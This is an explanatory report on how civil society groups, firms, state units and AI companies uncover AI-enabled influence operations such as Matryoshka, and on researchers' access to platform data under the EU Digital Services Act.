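# How volunteers and civil society investigate AI-enabled influence operations

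## Who investigates influence operations, and what each group can see

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against voters in other countries, marketing firms run them for paying clients, and political operators run them at home. Operators usually use fake social media accounts and websites made to look like local newspapers, and sometimes an invented expert or institute. Many now use generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) for part of this work.

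Platforms, AI companies and some governments employ teams to find influence operations. Outside investigators, who do not work for the platform, AI company or state concerned, also do much of this work. Some are salaried researchers, while others investigate unpaid, after work and under a pseudonym.

### What the terms cover

Definitions of influence operations differ slightly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) treats concealment of identity or intentions as part of what makes an operation covert. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats concealment as typical but not required, so it counts four accounts whose users wrote copy for RT and Sputnik, which are openly Russian state media. Those users hid the route their claims took, passing them through a chain of outlets so that each claim looked independently confirmed.

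Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower idea from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It means accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Meta also describes it as an effort to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. Meta's rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies the term to the more sophisticated deceptions by hostile actors, and a broader ban covers other networks of fake accounts.

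Meta judges the deception, not the message, so a network can break its rule while posting true articles. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes Russian operators who, before Armenia's election of June 2026, used fake accounts to repeatedly promote genuine news stories that suited them. But an investigator who looks only for fake accounts would miss the FM radio station in the Central African Republic for which Anthropic found a Russian-speaking user producing scripts.

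"AI-enabled" covers any use of generative AI in an operation, from translating articles to building software that runs fake accounts. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) describes a network, very likely in China, that used language models to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN. Meta removed accounts whose operators had used AI to invent analysts, with profile photos, biographies and face-to-camera videos. Operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for programs to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. A Turkish technology company used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build a system for running about a thousand fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The system put each account through a warm-up period, so that it would pass for a real user's, before using it in the operation.

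The most automated accounts are run by software agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps and adjust to the results without a person directing each one. As of August 2026, Meta had not seen hostile actors use such agents on a large scale, though it had found networks that generated and posted comments automatically.

Every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour in that Meta report used generative AI somewhere, if only for a profile picture, so readers learn very little from the label "AI-enabled". It is more useful to know what the AI was used for and whether the operation could have worked without it.

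### Five groups of investigators

Volunteer trackers are the least visible of the five. The Bot Blocker project, better known as antibot4navalny, is an anonymous group that follows Russian operations on X. In *Antibot4Navalny*, a 2024 interview in The Record, one of its leaders described a team with one full-time member, some regular contributors and a few dozen followers who help when the group needs a special skill. The group looks for the accounts that push false stories and for what those accounts have in common, rather than trying to rebut individual stories, which appear faster than anyone can answer them. While tracking Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for cloning newspaper websites, the group noticed that the bots aimed at Americans had names beginning with D, those aimed at the French with J and those aimed at Germans with R.

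Journalists rely on this work. AFP used the group's data to pick out about 50 posts on the social network Bluesky, according to Courthouse News. The posts were part of Matryoshka, a pro-Kremlin operation that forges news reports and that other investigators call Operation Overload or Storm-1679.

In spring 2026, a second collective, dTeam, worked with Clemson University on a case in which someone had broken into hundreds of real Bluesky accounts and posted fake news reports from them, according to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. One victim, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, learned of the post on his account only when a reporter contacted him.

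The "elves" of central and eastern Europe are older and far more numerous. *The Role of Cyber “Elves” Against Russian Information Operations* (Klečková, 2022) reports that they began in Lithuania in 2014 with fewer than 20 people and had about 4,000 volunteers in 13 countries by 2021. Members are anonymous, so an outsider would struggle to check the count. They reject hacking and use only legal methods. Euronews (2022) found accountants, media workers and IT specialists among them. Not all of their work is investigation. The Czech elves, for instance, monitor claims about the war in Ukraine and try to debunk them quickly, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe’s Cyber “Elves” Are Helping Their Comrades in Ukraine*. This is useful, but it does not by itself establish who made the claims or whether anyone coordinated them.

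Nonprofits and university labs have paid staff who work under their own names and publish regularly. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, for example, is dTeam's partner on Bluesky. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an international research organisation, traced part of Doppelganger to a Moscow marketing company. EU DisinfoLab (2020), based in Brussels, drew on its monitoring of European campaigns to argue that different kinds of disinformation may need different regulation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) publishes investigations, including one into a "digital army" of paid activists in Moldova's 2025 election. It has also trained open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material, since 2019.

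Firms do similar work as a business. Graphika, the American company that published *Cheap Tricks*, found the network of 11 websites and 16 matching social media accounts that recycled CGTN's articles. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, has investigated Matryoshka and helped name it Operation Overload.

VIGINUM, the French government's service for detecting foreign digital interference, is the best-known European state unit investigating influence operations. It uses publicly accessible data and is not itself an intelligence agency, although the French government also has several of those.

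Teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta investigate misuse of their own products and publish some of their findings in threat reports. Meta sees an operation when it reaches people on Meta's platforms, while OpenAI and Anthropic may see it earlier, when the operators are still writing prompts.

### What each group can see

All of these groups can see public posts, within the limits each platform sets. They can also examine web infrastructure: who registered a domain and when, which server hosts it, where its links redirect, and what its page code contains. Di Salvo (2026), in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, adds money flows and traces left by AI systems to the evidence that outsiders can use. Access to other evidence varies much more between groups.

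| Group | Public posts | Web infrastructure | Login and payment records | Prompts | Secret intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer trackers | Yes, within platform limits | Yes | No | Only those that operators publish by mistake | No |
| Nonprofits and university labs | Yes, sometimes with research access | Yes | Rarely, if a company shares them | Only by mistake, or if a company shares them | No |
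| Firms | Yes, often with commercial tools | Yes | Rarely, if a client or company shares them | Only by mistake, or if a company shares them | Not normally |
| State units | Yes | Yes | Through legal powers or cooperation | Through legal powers or cooperation | Sometimes, from the state's own services |
| Platform teams (Meta) | Yes, plus non-public activity on their own service | Yes | Yes, for their own service | Only from their own AI products | Only if a state shares it |
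| AI company teams (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for their own customers | Yes, for their own models | Only if a state shares it |

Outsiders can sometimes see the prompts, or instructions, that an operator typed into an AI model, but they cannot rely on finding them. The operators of CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, left some prompts in their published articles. A web address in the source code of one of the sites that recycled CGTN content contained a request for a "vibrant and sleek" logo.

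In the case of the International Burke Institute, OpenAI could see prompts and Meta could see advertising payments, but volunteers had access to neither. The institute presented itself as a community of experts in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI saw its promoters write prompts in Russian, connect through VPNs and tell ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI passed information to Meta, which removed 24 accounts and Pages and could see that they had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it paid in Guatemalan quetzales.

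OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website credited to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Another called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition"; *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. Anyone could have found these signs online in an afternoon, yet as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had reported the operation before. The table shows what each group could see if it looked, but there are many more websites than people checking them. Even with the prompts, OpenAI could not determine how a handful of real people in Israel, who seemed to have represented the institute, were connected to the operators in Russia.

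Civil society groups also give leads to AI companies. Anthropic found its Central African case after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks the Russian mercenary group. The project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens once an operation goes live, and that it then relies on open-source research, industry data and press reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators also spread their work over several websites and platforms, and sometimes over more than one AI model. A complete account of an operation nearly always needs evidence from more than one of the groups in the table.

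### Actor, Behaviour, Content

Investigators commonly sort their findings using the scheme in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019). The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides their role. Behaviour means the techniques, such as automated accounts or paid engagement, that make a few people look like many. Content is the posts themselves. In the Bluesky case, Clemson named the Social Design Agency, a company in Moscow, as the actor. The behaviour was the hijacking of real people's accounts, and the content was forged news video. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed distribution as a fourth heading.

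The scheme is helpful here because its three parts are not equally visible. Every user can read the content, but the actor and behaviour are much harder to make out from outside, and François called the gap in information between the platforms and everyone else "immense". The scheme also guards against the common mistake of inferring the actor from the content, since plenty of people hold pro-Russian opinions without anyone paying them.

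Generative AI makes content an even weaker clue. In late 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy could point to bad grammar, watermarked faces and stiff synthetic presenters. By August 2026, Meta was describing videos in which an invented person matched their profile photo throughout. Meta found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which are harder for operators to disguise.

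### Four tests of an oversight layer

Nobody gave outside investigators a mandate. VIGINUM answers to the French state, and Meta's team enforces rules that users accept when they sign up. But Antibot4navalny, dTeam and the elves started investigating on their own initiative, and the nonprofits chose the subject themselves and sought donors. European law gives some researchers rights to platform data but doesn't require them to investigate. No authority decides which countries or languages investigators must cover, or who takes over when a group's only full-time member quits.

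A society may come to depend on volunteers and civil society groups to help oversee the people who run influence operations and the companies whose products those people use. It can do so safely only if the groups can see enough of what both are doing, are independent, can prove what they say, and their findings lead to action.

What investigators can see depends partly on their access to platform data, which they can lose. Antibot4navalny used machine learning to find bots at scale until Twitter, now X, ended free use of the programming interface that let software collect posts in bulk. In 2024 the group told The Record that it was still struggling to recover. The platforms and languages that investigators cover matter as much. Those who watch X closely in English and French may see nothing of a Telegram channel in Romanian.

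Volunteers are independent in ways that state units and company teams are not, but they also have a cause. Klečková reports that the elves take no pay and stand apart from governments. VIGINUM has an interest in what it investigates, because France is a favourite target of Matryoshka. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish and says that it picked the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. Most of the volunteers described here organised against Russian propaganda, so they have little reason to look for operations like the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria in Meta's 2026 report, which used fake journalists to build support for Ukraine's military.

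Outsiders can prove more than their limited view suggests, because other people can repeat work based on public traces. The German newsroom CORRECTIV and the forensics organisation Qurium followed Doppelganger's chain of web redirects to traces leading towards the Russian defence ministry. Di Salvo writes that DFRLab and the US Justice Department later corroborated the findings. Readers of a company's threat report can check the websites and accounts it lists, but they largely have to trust the company about the prompts and login records.

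The last test, whether something happens as a result, depends on people the investigators do not control. The Justice Department seized about thirty Doppelganger domains, and Bluesky has removed up to a couple of thousand of the hijackers' posts. Neither step permanently stopped the operators. Doppelganger went quiet on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 but returned in March, targeting voters in Hungary.

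## Finding a campaign

An investigation usually begins with one small thing that looks wrong, such as an odd email, a news video that no newsroom made, or a website with no staff. The investigator then has to find out whether it is part of a larger operation. The starting point affects which parts of an operation investigators see and which operations nobody notices.

### Where the first lead comes from

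Some leads are tips from people who have seen an operation up close, like the one INPACT gave Anthropic about the Central African Republic. A tip can reveal material that a search of public posts can't find, such as messages in an inbox. But the person who sends it may be mistaken or have an ulterior motive. Matryoshka's operators, for example, write to journalists posing as concerned citizens who have seen something online and want it checked. An investigator therefore has to ask who sent a tip and why, as well as whether it is true.

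Volunteer trackers more often start from repetition. A single fake BBC video could be one person's joke. If ten videos follow the same template and accounts with no followers post them within minutes of one another, they look more like the work of an organized operation. The tracker can then search for other videos that use the template. Ordinary users also copy jokes, hashtags and video styles from each other, so a shared format is only a reason to look closer.

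A suspicious website can lead to others like it. VIGINUM's *ПОРТАЛ КОМБАТ* (2024), the Russian edition of its *Portal Kombat* report, describes at least 193 pro-Russian "information portals" with similar characteristics. They first covered local news in Russia and Ukraine, then turned to the occupied Ukrainian territories after the Russian invasion. Any one of them might have passed for an ordinary local news site. But similarities between sites can be innocent, because thousands of unrelated sites use the same hosting company or page design.

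Operators sometimes accidentally publish stray text from an AI tool, as CopyCop's did. An investigator can search for that text and may find it on other sites. On its own, the mistake shows only that someone used a model and didn't proofread, which is also true of many honest publishers.

Leaks are rarer but much more informative. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) drew on hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency, the company that ran Doppelganger. The agency kept a folder of press coverage and reposts to show the administration. It included a false story from late 2023 about "Zelensky's yacht", which members of the US Congress had repeated, and articles debunking it. The folder also held reports on the Stars of David that appeared on buildings in Paris in November 2023. A search for fake accounts would not have connected that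 graffiti with a marketing company. However, contractors have reason to impress their clients, so a story's presence in the folder does not prove that the agency invented it.

Finally, a company may disclose misuse of its own product. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisits a Russian operation that the company had first written about a year earlier. The operators were producing material aimed at Africa and the UK, and OpenAI banned their accounts. They had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, which they posted on YouTube. Because these videos were public, outside investigators could use them to continue the investigation.

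One clue often leads to another. In the Matryoshka case, volunteers started with a repeated format on X, and fact-checkers supplied tips from their inboxes. Paid researchers who had been following the same fakes on Telegram combined these leads.

### How Matryoshka came to light

Antibot4navalny dates the start of the campaign to 5 September 2023, when an account on X replied to the American streaming service Hulu with a fake BBC news video. The video claimed that government pressure had made Hulu cancel a series about politicians who use drugs, and that the first episode would have been about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The volunteers and AFP published their findings in January 2024.

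The volunteers had noticed that one account would post a fake, and a different account would then share that post in a reply to a newsroom or fact-checker, asking whether it was true. The campaign is called Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls, because one post sat inside another. Fact-checkers with little interest in Ukraine received the requests too. The New Arab's *Pro-Kremlin propaganda targets TNA sister publication Misbar, other MENA fact-checkers* (2024) reports that the volunteers had recorded 13 requests to Misbar, a Middle Eastern fact-checker, by 18 January. The New Arab's journalists verified the figure themselves. Misbar had answered one request, publishing a full debunking of a supposed Banksy mural two weeks after an account asked about it.

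VIGINUM later described the routine in detail in *MATRIOCHKA* (2024). Two or three accounts, which it calls seeders, posted the fake within minutes of each other. Some 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three "quoters" began sharing those posts beneath the targets' latest messages, about one every 45 seconds for several hours. Each round had 50 to 150 targets, and VIGINUM counted at least 90 rounds between September 2023 and June 2024. Within each country, the quoters approached targets in the same order, which suggests they were working down a list.

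The posting was probably done by people rather than software. One quoter pasted in text that belonged to another. The operators also tagged a user named @unclelobs among a series of French media accounts, apparently confusing the user with the magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*. The operation was not very automated in its first year, and the volunteers could recognise it because its staff repeated the same steps by hand.

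Meanwhile, CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London-based nonprofit, had been following the same fakes on Telegram. They then learned that fact-checkers were receiving emails with links to similar material. No search of X or Telegram could have found these emails. EU DisinfoLab coordinated their collection, and in March and April 2024 more than 20 organisations handed over the ones they had received. Many of the fact-checkers had already recognised the messages as part of a disinformation campaign, according to EFCSN, the European network of fact-checking organisations.

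In *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) analysed 221 of these emails. A single newsroom would have seen occasional polite messages from strangers, but comparing the messages showed that most were identical. Nearly all came from Gmail addresses that combined a first name, a surname and a number, and their subject lines were requests such as "Please check". The emails contained 175 links to Telegram and 53 to X. They arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped over the Ascension Day holiday.

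The emails also showed that the operators wanted publicity, even from articles labelling their video as fake. When a journalist at CORRECTIV replied with an assessment of the stories, the sender expressed respect for it and asked whether as many people as possible could see the newsroom's work. *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst's own summary of the investigation, counts more than 250 fact-checks and debunks that mentioned the fakes.

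The researchers' best-known figure, more than 800 targeted organisations, comes from posts on X, not from the emails. Matryoshka's accounts approached these media outlets, fact-checkers and others in nearly 2,400 posts.

In September 2024, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) reported on a dataset of about 71,000 emails sent to nearly 250 organisations since January, over twelve times as many recipients as the company had known about in June. For *AI-powered propaganda*, Debunk.org, one of the targets, analysed 339 emails from its own inbox, more than Atanasova and colleagues had from all their contributors. A few hundred emails were enough to recognise the pattern but gave almost no idea of its size.

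### Rising output, and more use of AI

Matryoshka did not depend on generative AI at first. Hannes Mareen, an image forensics researcher who examined its fake graffiti for the June 2024 report, thought a designer had probably drawn it in ordinary graphics software and laid it over photographs of real walls. That October, Recorded Future's *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024) described AI voiceovers and some early use of AI images.

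The next CheckFirst and Reset Tech report, in 2025, found that AI tools had helped make most of the new material. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert's WIRED article on the report, gives totals for periods of different lengths, so the figures below are converted to monthly rates. Each period includes its first and last months.

| What the researchers counted | Earlier period | Per month | Later period | Per month |
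|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique items of content | 230 (July 2023 to June 2024) | 19 | 587 (September 2024 to May 2025) | 65 |
| Videos | 150 (June 2023 to July 2024) | 11 | 367 (September 2024 to May 2025) | 41 |
| Emails | About 71,000 (January to September 2024) | 7,900 | Up to 170,000 (September 2024 to May 2025) | Up to 18,900 |

On these figures, the output of new content more than tripled. The researchers described the later period as eight months, which would put the rate at 73 items a month. The baseline is less certain, because Atanasova and colleagues had originally reported over 250 pieces of content between August 2023 and April 2024, or about 28 a month. Against that rate, output more than doubled. By 2025 the researchers also knew much better where to look, and that alone would have raised the count. They attributed the increase to free consumer AI tools, which is plausible,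 but it is hard for outsiders to separate the effect of better tools from that of more staff or a bigger budget. The number of emails from the operators also more than doubled, and the researchers found that AI had not written those.

AI changed what the operators could fake. *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst's summary of the 2025 report, says the operators had used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. antibot4navalny had found some of these fakes, a series of videos with cloned voices of professors.

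The Russian investigative outlet The Insider worked with the volunteers on the case. Its article *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes how each video opened with genuine footage of an academic introducing themselves, then cut to other images while a cloned voice kept talking. In one, Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol, began by discussing folklore. His cloned voice then called Zelensky a vampire who fed on the lives of Ukrainian soldiers. The investigators found the original recording, which was about folklore and vampires but did not mention Ukraine. Hutton and the university confirmed that the political statements were not his.

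The speaker's face disappears from these videos just as the political content begins, which is a useful lead. Because the volunteers were already watching the accounts that spread them, they also noticed posts in Dutch, Spanish, Indonesian, Thai and Portuguese, which they had not seen from Matryoshka before. Someone looking for propaganda in Thai might never have connected it with a campaign about Ukraine.

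*Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation at Clemson University with help from antibot4navalny and dTeam. In January and February 2025, the investigators found Matryoshka accounts on Bluesky in the names of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, who were on X but had not yet joined Bluesky. The accounts promoted right-wing German politics before that year's federal election. The operators created these accounts themselves, whereas in 2026 they hijacked existing ones.

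The volunteers gave the university team a way into a network that they had been following for over a year. The partnership was less suited to warning the public quickly, at least through this report, which Clemson published in March 2026, 13 months after the German election.

### Turning a pattern into a rule

By 2026, investigators knew enough about Matryoshka to look for it before an election instead of waiting for someone to report a fake. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), a study for ISD of Germany's state and municipal elections that September, shows how this works.

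ISD found 269 posts on X between 24 June and 1 September, on 21 different days, all of them weekdays. If someone picked 21 days at random from that 70-day period, which had 50 weekdays, all 21 would be weekdays only about once in 5,700 attempts. About 61 percent of the posts appeared between three and seven in the afternoon, German time, often in bursts with around eight minutes between posts. The emails of 2023 and 2024 had also been sent during the working week. This suggests people doing a job, though a legitimate press office would keep similar hours.

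The posts were just as regular. Each had a one-sentence false claim, followed by the names of many media organisations (16 in one example) and usually a video or image with a stolen logo. Twenty of the 31 impersonated outlets were German, but only seven of the 269 posts were in German. About 40 percent of the videos appeared to have AI voiceovers. The earlier figure counted any use of AI, so this doesn't mean that the operators had cut back on it since 2025.

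They also reused old material. One video used a clip of the actor James Marsters from Cameo, a website where celebrities sell short personal messages. It had already circulated with a hashtag against sending weapons to Zelensky, and it reappeared with one calling for the division of Germany.

An election monitor can use these habits to check routinely for new campaigns. The monitor can use the electoral calendar to choose which country to watch. Parties in government will probably be the main targets, as they were in past campaigns. The monitor can search X for short posts that tag many newsrooms at once, concentrating on weekday afternoons, and compare the results with videos saved from earlier campaigns. The monitor should save new posts immediately, because platforms sometimes remove them before anyone has made a record.

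No single sign is enough to identify a post as Matryoshka's. Ordinary people tag journalists too, and plenty of harmless videos have synthetic voices. ISD recommends combining the signs. In *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, its analysts also considered when an account was created, whether its images contained QR codes or puzzle pieces, and whether suspected bots interacted with it. A post that shows several of these signs is worth having a person review, along with the account that published it.

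Other campaigns from the same year give some idea of how well the rule applies elsewhere. The Insider's *The Kremlin’s Matryoshka bot network brings Sweden’s prime minister* (2026) describes seven fake videos that appeared on X within an hour in mid-August, less than a month before Sweden's election. They fit the pattern of short bursts. In November antibot4navalny found another wave of videos before Spain's election, carrying the logos of Euronews, Reuters, AFP and *El País*. One of these videos reused the German theme. It had an economist calling for both Catalan independence and the renewed division of Germany, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

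The weekday rule did less well. Before the US midterms, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported at least eight posts on 11 and 12 September, and 12 September was a Saturday. Anyone who used the rule to filter out weekend posts would have missed part of that campaign, though it is still a sensible guide to when a small team should work.

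Searching for known features is also circular. Investigators who find posts by looking for stolen logos and long lists of tagged newsrooms will conclude that Matryoshka uses stolen logos and tags newsrooms. If its staff also ran a different kind of account, the search would miss it, and the operation would seem more uniform than it is. A team can partly guard against this by setting aside time to look at material that does not fit the search rule, and by following known accounts to see what else they post.

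### What this way of finding campaigns misses

Searching for recurring signs won't help trackers find a single campaign run before one local election with new accounts and a new format, because they have nothing to compare it with. They may still find it through a tip or a mistake by the operator, but experience with Matryoshka will help very little.

Closed channels, such as email and WhatsApp, are a bigger gap. Matryoshka had been sending emails since at least August 2023, before its first known post on X, but researchers could not examine them as a set until the recipients shared them the following spring. Those recipients were professional fact-checkers, who are much more likely than most people to notice such a message and pass it on. A false story in a family WhatsApp group reaches nobody whose job is to report it. Some open channels also go unwatched. ISD left Telegram out of one of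 its studies of Matryoshka because posts there often seemed to be aimed at Russian speakers. That was sensible for a study of foreign interference, but it excluded the place where many of the fakes first appear.

What investigators find also depends on the languages and countries they cover. For ISD's *Stolen voices*, analysts searched for stories and countries that Russian operations commonly target, and acknowledge that some posts fell outside those searches. VIGINUM found that Matryoshka had approached accounts in Burundi, Sudan, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. But the 18 organisations that Atanasova and colleagues thank for sharing emails include none from Africa or Latin America. With different contributors, the researchers might have identified different main targets. A campaign may go unreported despite plenty of public evidence if no tracker reads its language.

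Careful operators are the hardest to find, and investigating Matryoshka is poor practice for finding them because its staff email their fakes to fact-checkers and tag dozens of newsrooms. VIGINUM's list of their targets even includes antibot4navalny, the group that exposed them. Most operators want to persuade people without attracting investigators, so they have no reason to ask anyone to check their work. They can also vary their timing, write in the local language and retire an account before it becomes familiar.

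The known cases may therefore be the clumsy ones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that generative AI had made operations faster and larger, while the quality of their content remained low. But they studied well-documented operations, and poor quality is one reason operations get documented. If AI has helped other operators produce convincing work, outsiders are less likely to have found it. The finding is good evidence about the operations studied but much weaker evidence about undetected ones.

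A campaign can go undiscovered without being sophisticated. The International Burke Institute was careless, and outsiders still seem to have missed it. Nobody can say how many hidden campaigns are skilful and how many were merely overlooked, since neither kind appears in the record.

Some leads can reveal a campaign even when its posts are not recognisable. An AI company can see suspicious prompts even if the finished articles look flawless, and a leak can expose work that never appeared online. But operators can run downloadable models on their own computers, where no AI company sees the prompts. If they post only in closed groups, outside investigators will probably learn of the campaign only when someone in the group passes on a message or one of the operators' staff leaks the files.

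## Getting data from the platforms

Once investigators have a lead, they need hundreds or thousands of posts in a form that software can sort, so they can learn how many accounts are involved and when each one posted. The platforms hold that data. Several have made it more expensive or harder to get since 2023, while EU law has given researchers a right to some of it.

### Ways to collect posts

The simplest method is to open the accounts, read them and save what they post. ISD's 2026 study of Matryoshka in Germany covered 269 posts, which one person could read in a day. Reading by hand works much less well for the thousand or so fake accounts that the Turkish company ran on X, because an investigator would have to compare them all with each other.

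Scraping means using a program that opens web pages as a browser would and copies what they show. It requires little besides a programmer's time, but the program fails whenever the platform redesigns its pages or blocks the computer running it. Platforms commonly forbid scraping in their terms of service. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X has sued researchers over data collection.

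Some companies license posts from platforms and sell access through a search dashboard, mostly to marketing departments. The vendor already has the platforms' permission, so the customer runs little legal risk. But the vendor decides which platforms to include, and few volunteers can afford a subscription.

Many platforms offer an official interface, or API, through which software can request posts in bulk, with dates and account details attached. The platform decides who may use it and how much they may take, and the data can be poor. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". An investigator who counts posts through a faulty interface will undercount them and can't tell by how much.

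| Route | Cost | Coverage | Delay | Legal risk | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand | Time | What a person can find and save | None | Low | Anyone |
| Scraping | A programmer's time | Whatever the site displays | Days to set up | High where the terms forbid it | Anyone with the skills |
| Paid monitoring tools | A subscription | Platforms the vendor has licensed | Days | Low | Paying customers |
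| Official interfaces | From nothing to $5,000 or more a month | Public posts, up to a quota | Minutes to weeks | Low if users keep to the terms | Depends on the platform |
| DSA, public data | Should be free | Public data from the largest services | No fixed deadline; often over a month at X | Low for eligible researchers | Non-commercial researchers studying risks in the EU |
| DSA, non-public data | Many hours of staff time | Almost anything the largest services hold | 80 working days or more | Strict duties to protect the data | Vetted researchers |

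None of these routes reaches a private inbox, so emails like Matryoshka's still have to come from the people who received them.

### How the free tools closed

In 2021 Twitter opened a free academic version of its data interface (API). Approved researchers could collect 10 million posts a month and search all public posts back to 2006. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that the company, now X, withdrew free research access in 2023.

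This ended antibot4navalny's automated search for bots and took away much of investigators' ability to study past activity. With the archive, someone who found a fake account in March could collect all its past posts and look for other accounts that had posted the same words at the same minute, even months before anyone suspected them. Without it, an investigator may have only what they saved after they became suspicious. Other researchers also found it harder to repeat a collection and check the result.

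In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting attention, often within minutes. Newsrooms had used it to notice false stories while they were still spreading. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, lets users search more kinds of material, but Meta restricted it to approved researchers at universities and nonprofits, which excluded reporters at commercial newspapers.

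### Prices and limits

The X price below comes from Marsh and Seiling in February 2026, and the other figures come from the companies' developer documentation in 2025. Platforms change these terms often, so anyone planning a project should check them again.

| Platform | Main route | Price | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Paid interface, "Pro" tier | $5,000 or more a month | 1 million posts a month |
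| Facebook and Instagram | Meta Content Library | No charge from Meta to approved researchers | 500,000 results a week |
| TikTok | Research interface | Free to approved researchers | 1,000 requests a day, with up to 100 records each |
| YouTube | Public developer interface | Free | 10,000 units a day; a search uses 100 |
| Telegram | Public developer interface | Free | No published daily quota, but Telegram slows heavy users |
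| Bluesky | Open feed of all public posts | Free | None on the live feed |

X data costs $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, which a group with one full-time member can't afford. YouTube's allowance comes to 100 searches a day, which is enough to follow a known set of channels but too few to search for new ones in 20 languages.

Differences in data access also affect which campaigns the public hears about. Anyone can record every public post on Bluesky for free, so investigators may find more campaigns there than on Facebook, even if operators are more active on Facebook. The number of campaigns exposed on a platform is therefore a poor measure of how many it has.

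### The right to public data

The DSA gives researchers two separate rights to platform data. One, public-data access under Article 40(12), covers what anyone can see on a service. It has applied since 2023 to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bluesky is far below that threshold, and Telegram reported an EU audience below it in 2025.

Researchers apply directly to the platform. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in *Article 40 DSA* (2025) that national regulators can't apply for them. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data they request, and use it only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list harm to elections and civic debate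 among those risks, so most work on influence operations in Europe should qualify.

If the application succeeds, the platform must provide the data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible, but the law sets no deadline in days. A researcher who gets a refusal, or no answer, can complain to a national regulator or the European Commission. The Commission does not rule on individual complaints, but uses them to decide whether a platform is systematically breaking the law. Complaining to the Commission may therefore help later applicants, but it won't get a researcher data in time for an election a month away.

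Results vary widely by platform. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found that researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data in the first year. Later tracking found that X had rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three quarters, according to notes on a conference talk by Axel Bruns, an internet researcher who attended it. Some of these figures come from researchers who chose to report their outcomes, so the true rates may differ. The approval rate also doesn't measure the quality of the data, which was the complaint about TikTok.

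### The X, Meta and TikTok cases

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. According to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), the grounds were the misleading blue checkmark, a lack of transparency, and X's failure to give researchers public data. Marsh and Seiling attribute €40 million of the fine to the failure on researcher access.

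They could study the reasons because Republicans in the US House of Representatives published the decision, partly redacted, in January 2026. For the first five months after the right took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. Three employees handled them part-time. In May 2024 X's acceptance rate was 4.7 percent. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It would also ask for more detail on one point and then reject the application on another.

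Marsh and Seiling describe how X's rules would have kept a researcher in the United States from getting data for a study of information operations against elections in several countries, including some in the EU. X would have rejected the application because the researcher lived outside the EU. It would also have objected that the project studied how hostile actors used X rather than how X itself worked, and that some of the posts did not concern the EU.

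The Commission rejected each of those reasons. On its reading of the law, researchers can live anywhere and don't need an employer or institution. They can study how people use a platform, and collect posts about other countries when this helps them understand a risk in the EU. Charging for access breaks the law, at least when researchers have no free alternative.

The Commission also decided that X can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. Researchers don't need X's permission first, because waiting for it could cause undue delay. X may still detect and block the scraper, and the researcher would then have to show X that they are eligible before continuing. Being able to start without permission may be the most useful part of the decision for an investigator following a campaign that could be over in a week.

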